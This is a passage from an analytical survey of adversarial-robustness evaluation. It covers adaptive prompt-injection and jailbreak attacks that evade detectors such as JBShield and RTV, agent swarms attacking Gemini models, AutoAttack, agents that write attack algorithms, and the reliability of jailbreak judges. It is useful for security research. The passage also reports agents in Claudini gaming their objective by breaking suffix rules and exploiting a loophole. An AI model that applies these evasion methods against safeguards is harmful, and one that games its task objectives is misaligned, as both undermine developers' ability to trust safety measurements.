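Nasr and colleagues used only one or two attacks per defense, but this cannot have made the defenses look weaker than they are. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited the scoring, and a better-chosen attack could only have raised the success rates. The defenses are hard to rank, though, because PIGuard may have faced an attack poorly suited to it. The benchmarks also differ. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on circuit breakers had to produce a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers across defenses. They chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the study does not estimate what share of all defenses would fail.

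Attackers often don't need the unlimited computing power they are assumed to have. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense, and an attacker with an ordinary account could send that many.

A more serious limitation is that the search against the filters received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger usually sees neither a score nor the agent's response, and may learn only whether the stolen data arrives. Such an attacker could practice on a private copy of the system, at least where the detector is public, but the injection would then have to work on the real system. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readable injections may transfer better, but their study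 did not test this.

Keeping the design secret gave less protection. The search broke MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defense, and the contest participants did not know about any of the defenses.

An automated attack can still fail because the attacking model is too weak. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 to search for injections that would work across many tasks. Against GPT-5 as the target, the success rate was 0.4% when GPT-5 Mini was the attacker and 4.7% when GPT-5 was. The 4.7% is an average over all attempts, and in 30% of the test cases at least one attempt succeeded over four independent runs. Some attacking models also refused to help, and a few wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them.

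### JBShield and its replacement

After breaking the jailbreak detector JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement and attacked that too, a step most attackers do not take.

JBShield's developers had not published the exact loss of their own adaptive attack, so Derya and Sunar built one in stages. Suppressing the model's internal signal to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all the prompts. Lowering only the harmful-content score, one of JBShield's two scores, raised success to 50%. Doing both raised it to 53.4% in the best configuration.

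The last improvement is smaller than it looks because the percentages count only requests for which the attack produced a suffix, which was 94 out of 100 for the simpler attack and 88 for the combined one. Both attacks succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. Evading one of the two scores was enough, since JBShield needs both to raise an alarm. A second part of JBShield, which tries to steer the model back toward refusing, reduced the highest attack success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

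The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with its refusal signal at three layers and five token positions. It compares these 15 numbers with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and flags any prompt far from both groups. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts built to evade JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

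They explain the low figure by a conflict between the attacker's aims, because suppressing refusal moves the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern. The attack's loss offers another possible explanation. To make a prompt look harmless, they added the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1, \quad \epsilon = 10^{-6},$$

where $d$ is the prompt's distance from the harmless group. GCG minimizes its loss, and this term gets smaller as $d$ grows, so the formula as printed would push prompts away from the harmless group and make detection more likely. The text describes the opposite aim, so this could be a misprint, and Derya and Sunar had not yet released their code.

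Even with the sign corrected, the term would have had little influence on the attack. The prompts that evaded JBShield had a median distance of about 7 from the nearest group, compared with about 2.7 for ordinary prompts. Reducing the distance from 7 to 3 changes the term by less than 0.01, while the part of the loss that suppresses refusal can change by as much as 2. In a trial on 20 prompts, larger values of $\lambda$ did no better, which is consistent with either a real conflict between the aims or a term with the wrong sign. The 7% is therefore much weaker evidence for RTV than the 53.4% is against JBShield.

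RTV caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent rewordings, fewer than JBShield did. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on only one model.

### Defenses that have held, and replies from developers

None of the twelve defenses makes an agent settle its plan before it reads untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out because an injection can't change an existing plan, so their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks. An agent that has to read an email to decide what to do next can't plan everything in advance.

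A related approach checks each action instead of the text. Progent, for example, compares every tool call with a set of rules and blocks any that the rules do not allow. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it independently on AgentDojo with a small open-weight model. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after reading new material, so the researchers disguised the malicious action as a routine step to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

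The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. It did not break Progent, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one has probably failed for reasons unrelated to the defense. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey. They used only one handwritten template, and their company sells security tools that work on the same principle as Progent. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

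*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. The attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a filter because a developer who knows the secret can search for it. Harmful advice can take any wording, so no comparable check exists for it.

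In a revised version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism, listing the search attack of Nasr and colleagues among those their model cannot resist and concluding that prompt injection remains unsolved. On a different benchmark, their own GCG attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model. They also found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 14.7% of the time on the same model before any defensive training. The defense therefore had little to stop, which helps explain why the original 2% was so uninformative.

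Larger developers have started to build their own adaptive attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI researchers trained against defending models and then used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant, mainly to prompt injection. They trained it less on multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content, the areas where the human testers had done so well in 2024.

By late 2026, attacks collected from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant Google's models had become robust. Their attacker used 16 agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. It broke Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, in 34 of 100 scenarios, and each of the others in at least 90. The choice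 of attacking model also mattered. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents, almost no attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 attempts, but 13% did when Gemini 4 Argon itself ran them.

These figures do not predict how often a real attack would work. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model, and the injected instructions were for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model that follows those instructions may still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger.

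They also ran a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside protections on, using the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. Their attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 attempts. The 2025 search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro within 13 queries in at least half of its scenarios. The two tests used different attacking models, but the gap is large enough that the newer system is probably harder to attack.

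## Standard attack suites and automated attack design

An adaptive attack can take an expert weeks to build, and a developer's own attempt may fail for reasons that readers can't see. Croce and Hein tried to remove the developer's choices about the attack with AutoAttack, an attack suite. The suite is a fixed group of attacks that runs with the same settings on every classifier and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

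### Automatic step sizes

PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defense look strong. AutoAttack uses a version called Auto-PGD, which sets the step size itself. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size in either of two cases:

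- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- neither the step size nor the highest loss found so far has changed since the last checkpoint.

After each halving, the search goes back to the best picture it has found. It therefore explores the whole norm ball at first and later refines its best result. The user chooses only the number of steps.

This rule modestly lowered average robust accuracy across 43 classifiers, from 54.84% under the best fixed setting of PGD to 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

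### A loss that rescaling cannot change

PGD normally maximizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier computes for label $i$ from its raw scores $z_i$, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the classifier is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any of the classifier's labels, but it can make the classifier so certain that the gradient rounds to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

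Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are the raw scores, and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$ are the same scores in descending order:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose the correct label scores 0 and the next two score −200 and −250. The loss is $-200/250 = -0.8$. Dividing every score by 100 gives $-2/2.5$, which is still −0.8. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between scores. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier's prediction is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

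The loss that Carlini and Wagner used against detectors in 2017 is also based on a difference of scores, but it has no denominator, so it still depends on the scale of the scores. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on some classifiers and never more than 5 points better.

### Four attacks on 49 classifiers

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
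- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and may query the classifier up to 5,000 times per picture.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the developers' figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation and restarted 180 times.

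The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under each attack. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the first three classifiers and 0.031, almost the same, for the last.

| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
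| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The second row is for a defense by Pang and colleagues, who trained a classifier with a new loss instead of cross-entropy. The classifier labels 93.52% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the row shows that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had almost no effect. The same search with the DLR loss made the classifier mislabel every picture. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke this defense by hand, found that the classifier's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. The classifier then assigns each wrong label a probability of around $10^{-87}$, which is stored as zero in single precision.

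The scale of the scores was only part of the problem, however. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the scores by a large constant, accuracy under their attack fell only from 24% to 18%. They reduced it to below 0.5% by working out how the classifier chooses its label and writing a loss function to match that process. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% without using any information about the classifier's design.

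Every attack in the suite does badly on some classifier. The largest shortfall against the best of the other three attacks was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A developer who ran only one of the first three could therefore have reported a badly inflated robustness figure in good faith.

AutoAttack is mostly automatic, but its users still have to notice when a defense is randomized and select a different version of the attack. Croce and Hein used that version, which averages each gradient over 20 runs and leaves out FAB, for nine tests of randomized defenses. It lowered accuracy in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

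### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. Developers can no longer choose which attacks determine their scores, and the entry rules are meant to exclude defenses that merely disrupt gradients. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each classifier and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Its maintainers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defenses to AutoAttack.

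Bunzel gives the leading CIFAR-10 score at the 8/255 limit as 75.28%, compared with 59.53% for the best classifier in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. Other image datasets are harder. Among the robust classifiers that Bunzel compared, the highest robust accuracy was 54% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit and 64% on ImageNet at the smaller limit of 4/255. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, robust classifiers were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

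### What a fixed suite misses

The k-Winners-Take-All defense, which makes a network's gradients useless, kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 0.16% with an attack built for it. The two figures come from different networks, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much further a hand-built attack lowers accuracy.

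In a follow-up, Croce and Hein ran Square Attack alone on the DenseNet with twice as many queries and ten restarts, and accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. More than half of the remaining robustness was therefore due to the suite's limited budget. They had reason to extend that attack only because they had looked at each attack's results separately and seen that the black-box search was beating the gradient attacks.

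Defenses that do extra computation on each picture cause similar trouble, because they often use randomness or long loops. Croce, Hein and others re-evaluated nine of these test-time defenses in 2022, and *AutoAdvExBench* lists their study among those that broke many defenses at once. The 2024 defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" had the same problem, doing far better under the four standard attacks than under an attack designed for it.

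A program can also choose which attacks go into a suite. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) start with an empty suite and repeatedly add whichever attack breaks the most additional pictures per step of computation. For example, an attack that breaks 20 more pictures in 50 steps is added before one that breaks 30 more in 100. They prove that the resulting suite achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the success rate of the best suite that uses the same candidate attacks and number of steps.

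That guarantee covers only the classifier used to build the suite, but the suites also worked well on others. Liu and colleagues built two, each for a different kind of limit on changes to the image, and tested them on 45 defenses from RobustBench. The new suites matched or beat earlier ones on all but one defense, and for 29 they found a lower accuracy than any found before. But this method can only combine existing attacks, so if every candidate fails against a defense, any combination of them will too.

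### Attack benchmarks for language models

No suite has the same standing for language models. HarmBench supplies harmful requests, code for a range of attacks and a judge. JailbreakBench has a smaller set of requests, a leaderboard and an archive of successful jailbreaks. Both make results easier to compare, but researchers usually report a separate success rate for each attack, which doesn't show how many requests the model would fulfill under at least one of the attacks.

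That combined figure can be much higher. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used three language models to attack agents in 21 scenarios. Together they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them found alone. Some of that gain came from making three times as many attempts. The attackers also needed feedback. They succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round and 7.9–16.8% when they had 15 rounds to learn from the target's responses.

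*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models, using 160 requests. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines a handwritten template with random changes to a suffix, had the highest average success rate, at 87%. The PromptGuard filter reduced that rate to 0%. PAIR and a related method, TAP, both of which rewrite requests in fluent language, still succeeded more than 15% of the time when all eight of the study's defenses were active. A suite of the attacks that do best on undefended models could therefore be a poor test of a filter.

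Newer toolkits try to automate adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to refine prompt injections against a given defense with few queries. In tests on ten defenses, some still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. HackAgent, an open-source toolkit, lets an attacking model run a chosen jailbreak algorithm against a target. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports using HackAgent to run four families of attack on two Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests. That is far more requests than most studies use, but adding requests does not make up for a weak attack.

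A packaged adaptive attack can also be weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, tried AutoDojo on one model and found that it succeeded little more often than the original fixed attacks. The paper left this result out of its main adaptive tests because the attack put so little pressure on the defense, and said that other attack strategies would be needed in that setting. This was more careful than reporting the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

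The closest counterpart to RobustBench may be a leaderboard from FAR.AI, a safety research organization, which ranks models by the estimated cost of jailbreaking them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates from under $300 to more than $14,000 for the four models in its first round.

### Why a list of prompts is not a suite

AutoAttack runs the same code on every classifier but computes new adversarial examples for each one. A static test set is more like a folder of altered images made for an earlier classifier.

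Chu and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B show how misleading such a list can be. Three handwritten jailbreaks that had been popular online succeeded on 0%, 2% and 0% of the requests, while GCG succeeded on 51% and the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues on 88%. With no jailbreak, 39% of the requests succeeded, so the handwritten jailbreaks made the model much more likely to refuse. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly trained models have learned to recognize them. One of the three succeeded on every request with DeepSeek-V3.

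Defenders can easily make a fixed list of attacks uninformative by training on it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every prompt on a public list of 1,000 jailbreaks. The attack success rate on the list will fall to nearly zero whether the model has learned to recognize harmful requests in any form or only the wording of those prompts. The list will stay uninformative for every later model trained on the same data. An attack algorithm can distinguish the two cases to some extent because it searches for new prompts that work on the retrained model.

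Developers can also overfit a defense to a particular attack algorithm. R2D2 was trained against GCG and resisted that attack far better than it resisted PAIR. This is a good reason to include very different attacks in a suite and to keep some of them out of training.

Old prompts are still useful as a quick first check. If a model fails on them, the developer learns, without having to search for new attacks, that it is vulnerable to attacks anyone can copy.

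### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve the search algorithms themselves. The agents wrote suffix-search programs like GCG, rather than writing jailbreaks directly. Each agent started with 33 published methods and their results. It then wrote a new variant, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, read the results, and repeated this cycle about a hundred times per run.

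The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether a message violates a safety policy. The goal was to make the model skip its reasoning and call a harmful request safe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its programs on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best program succeeded on 32 of them (80%), compared with 19 (47.5%) for the best published method. The best program from a separate run succeeded on 75%.

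The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. For each run of about a hundred attempts, Panfilov and colleagues reported the program with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests. Picking the best of so many results on a small test favors lucky ones. Choosing the best of 33 published methods does too, but less so because there are fewer candidates. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 13 requests, especially since two independent runs gave similar results. The figures also depend on the setup. Another abstract of *Claudini* gives success rates of 40% for the agents' programs and at most 10% for existing methods on the same model.

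For the second experiment, the agents practiced on an artificial task, making three small models output random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then ran the resulting programs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which the agents had never worked on. The best programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after its settings were automatically tuned. An attack counted as a success if the model printed one particular word, which is much easier than getting an agent to carry out a harmful task. Still, the result shows that the programs were better general-purpose optimizers and had not merely exploited a quirk of the models they were developed on.

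Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. Without the library of past methods, starting only from GCG and an internet connection, the agents did much worse. The table gives the lowest loss they reached on the artificial task:

| Agent | With all 33 methods | With GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
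| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

These are loss values, not success rates, so they don't show how many attacks would have failed. They do suggest that how well an agent tests a defense depends heavily on published work, and there may be little of it for an unusual new defense.

The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to lower the loss on the practice request by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed and by searching for lucky random seeds, neither of which helped on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that it could place the target text in the starting input. The rules permitted this, but it did not produce a better attack algorithm. The researchers told it to stop and excluded that version from the main comparison.

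### Agents that break published defenses

AutoAdvExBench is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. An agent gets the code of an image defense and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that stays within the limit on how much each image can be changed. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 with simplified code from a course on attacking defenses. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value.

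In the version published at a 2025 conference, a combination of agents broke 87% of the course defenses and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, according to *AutoAdvExBench*. An earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the 51 real defenses in four stages:

| Stage | Defenses that reached it |
|---|---|
| Running the defense correctly | 31 |
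| Computing usable gradients | 22 |
| A working one-step attack | 13 |
| A working PGD attack | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with insight into the defense. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. But the agents also never found a correct remedy for obfuscated gradients, a problem experts had learned to solve in 2018. Giving agents the published attack on a defense did not significantly help.

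Newer agents are much better at working with unfamiliar code, so 37% is probably well below what they could achieve now. A higher score would need careful interpretation, because several of these defenses have published breaks that a newer model may have seen in training.

### Can adaptation be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Panfilov and colleagues have since proposed that every new defense should at least be tested against attacks developed by agents. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because adapting an attack involves several tasks, and programs now do some of them.

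AutoAttack automated the tuning of the search, and Liu and colleagues automated the choice of attacks. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack's fixed suite on four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. The suite was enough to break two of them, reducing their accuracy to about 1% or less, but the k-Winners-Take-All network kept 18.5%. Two versions of the fourth, a randomized defense called ME-Net, kept 18.2% and 26.3%.

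Claudini's agents went further by rewriting the search algorithm, but the researchers gave them the loss and the target output. In the 2020 study, the hard part was often finding out why a reasonable loss did not lead to a successful attack. The safeguard model is an easier case because the target output, "safe", is exactly what the attacker wants. With refusal training, a better search for an agreeable opening can still produce a useless answer, as GCG often did even when it reached a low loss. An agent that only improves the optimizer could miss that problem.

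AutoAdvExBench tests whether agents can diagnose a defense, and its results refute the strongest reading of the 2020 claim. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the four researchers who made that claim, helped build the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues point out that the best way to attack an image defense had always been for a person to write code and run it. Agents can now write some of that code, but in 2025 they still failed on most real defenses.

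The proposal therefore makes sense as a minimum. If an agent breaks a defense, the result counts even though no person designed the attack. If the agent fails, how strongly that supports the defense depends on the agent, its library of methods, its computing budget and whether it could change the loss function. Developers would need to report all of these and check that the same agent can break a defense already known to be broken.

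The Claudini attacks also need gradients, so outsiders can't run them on models available only through a company's service. They don't directly apply to rules or permissions outside the model either. For these, a tester needs agents that work from the system's responses, like the swarm that Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini 4 Argon.

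## Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, but an attack on a language model produces text, and someone has to decide whether that text is harmful. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this among the reasons attacks have become harder to evaluate since researchers moved from images to language. They point out that even people have trouble judging harm, since a non-expert who reads instructions for a bomb can't easily tell whether the bomb would work. Harmful text also isn't always evidence of a new vulnerability, because the user may have asked the model to repeat a harmful passage.

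### From refusal phrases to model judges

The earliest automated judges searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it only tests whether the model refused in the expected words.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much phrase matching can overcount successful attacks. One of their attacks translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. They tried it with 50 requests on each of three models. Phrase matching counted 144 of the 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), while a language model that scored the answers for useful content counted 4 (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. This supports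 the lower figure, although Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the model judge against human labels.

That judge followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed after a similar experience. An earlier study had reported a 43% success rate for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. They wrote and collected 313 requests that the major developers all forbid and that have checkable answers, and designed a judge that measures how much a response would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is:

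$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. An answer rated 4 and 2 scores 0.5. A rambling answer that gets the lowest rating on both scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Five hired labelers rated 1,361 responses, and Souly and colleagues compared the median ratings with scores from nine automated judges. The table shows six of the judges, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks the attacks exactly as people do and −1 if it reverses the order.

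| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the response is a refusal | +0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

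HarmBench's classifier, which another team developed at the same time, did about as well as StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT outperformed the GPT-4 judge mainly at recognizing harmless responses. On responses that people rated at least partly harmful, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the GPT-4 judge.

Phrase matching ranks attacks badly partly because the jailbreaks that best overcome refusals tend to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

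### A Coin Flip for Safety

A judge can agree with people on average and still be unreliable on the responses that an attack selects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines such responses, using five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and plain requests, on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests. The researchers kept only responses that a small StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these and considered 1,437 (22%) harmful. They assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so technical mistakes don't explain the other 78%.

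The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a large Gemma model. Adjusting the threshold could not make the judges reliable. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

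"Coin flip" fairly describes accuracy on this set, but the way the researchers built the set partly explains it. One judge had already marked every response as harmful, so a second judge that always agreed with the first would be right exactly half the time. The set leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also can't show how often judges miss harm, because nobody labeled the responses that the first judge had marked as safe. The set can still be used to measure precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and 22% is alarming.

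Multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, can reverse a ranking. In one study, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the most harmful response, which creates many opportunities for a false positive. The correction is rough, because a request with ten flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

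Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Keeping only the 41 requests easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those requests supports a narrower claim and may leave out subtler harms such as propaganda.

### Errors in both directions

If a judge counts useless answers as harmful, the model looks less robust than it is. If it misses real harm, the model looks more robust. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

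$$\text{measured rate} = h\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%. If the true attack success rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, so a strong defense looks weaker than it is. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate is 56%, so a weak defense looks slightly stronger than it is.

Both kinds of error are common. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a defense for models that process audio. People checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had wrongly flagged 43 responses as harmful and missed only 3 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless remarks on the topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The reported attack success rates were therefore probably too high.

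*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the methods behind the leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of jailbreaking them, found mostly the opposite error. Its judges agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts and rarely flagged harmless responses, but they missed 11.4% of the successful jailbreaks in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. If a judge misses a third of successes and makes no other errors, a measured success rate of 20% means a true rate of 30%. Readers can't see this undercount in the overall agreement rate. The human labelers were also not experts in biology.

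A correction for one model may also be wrong for another. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, estimating the counts from a chart. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%. If the models were equally robust, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, so the judge had underestimated both models, but Claude by more. With the human figures, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 38% of the time.

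### A filter that resembles the judge

Many developers put a classifier after the model to block harmful answers. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defense can get a nearly perfect score if its classifier works like the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, and a classifier detects 54 of those answers. If a developer uses this classifier both to filter the model's answers and to judge whether attacks succeeded, the filter blocks the 54 and the judge misses the other 6. The measured success rate is then 0%, while the true rate is 6%. If the classifier detected only 10 of the 60, attackers would get 50 harmful answers and the measured rate would still be 0%.

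Two different classifiers can have the same problem, to a lesser degree, if they miss the same kinds of answers. A developer can check for this by having people read a sample of the answers that got through the filter.

A judge's bias favors the attack if the judge also guides the search. Nguyen and colleagues used the same Qwen3 model to write the prompts for a persuasion attack and to judge the results. That attack had the highest success rate under the Qwen3 judge, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under a separate classifier. The two judges measure somewhat different things, so using the same model for both tasks may explain only part of the gap.

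### Chance and small tests

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate from a small test is imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The usual approximation gives nearly the same answer:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.50 \pm 0.08.$$

This approximation fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. The exact method instead looks for the highest true rate at which zero successes in 100 would still have a 2.5% chance of happening:

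$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/100} \approx 3.6\%.$$

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports this bound for a result where resampling the data had produced an interval from 0 to 0. Bringing the bound below 1% would take about 370 requests without a success. These intervals account only for chance variation in which requests were sampled, and they assume that the test requests are a random sample of the ones the claim covers. They don't account for judge errors or a stronger attack.

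### One attempt and many

If each try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

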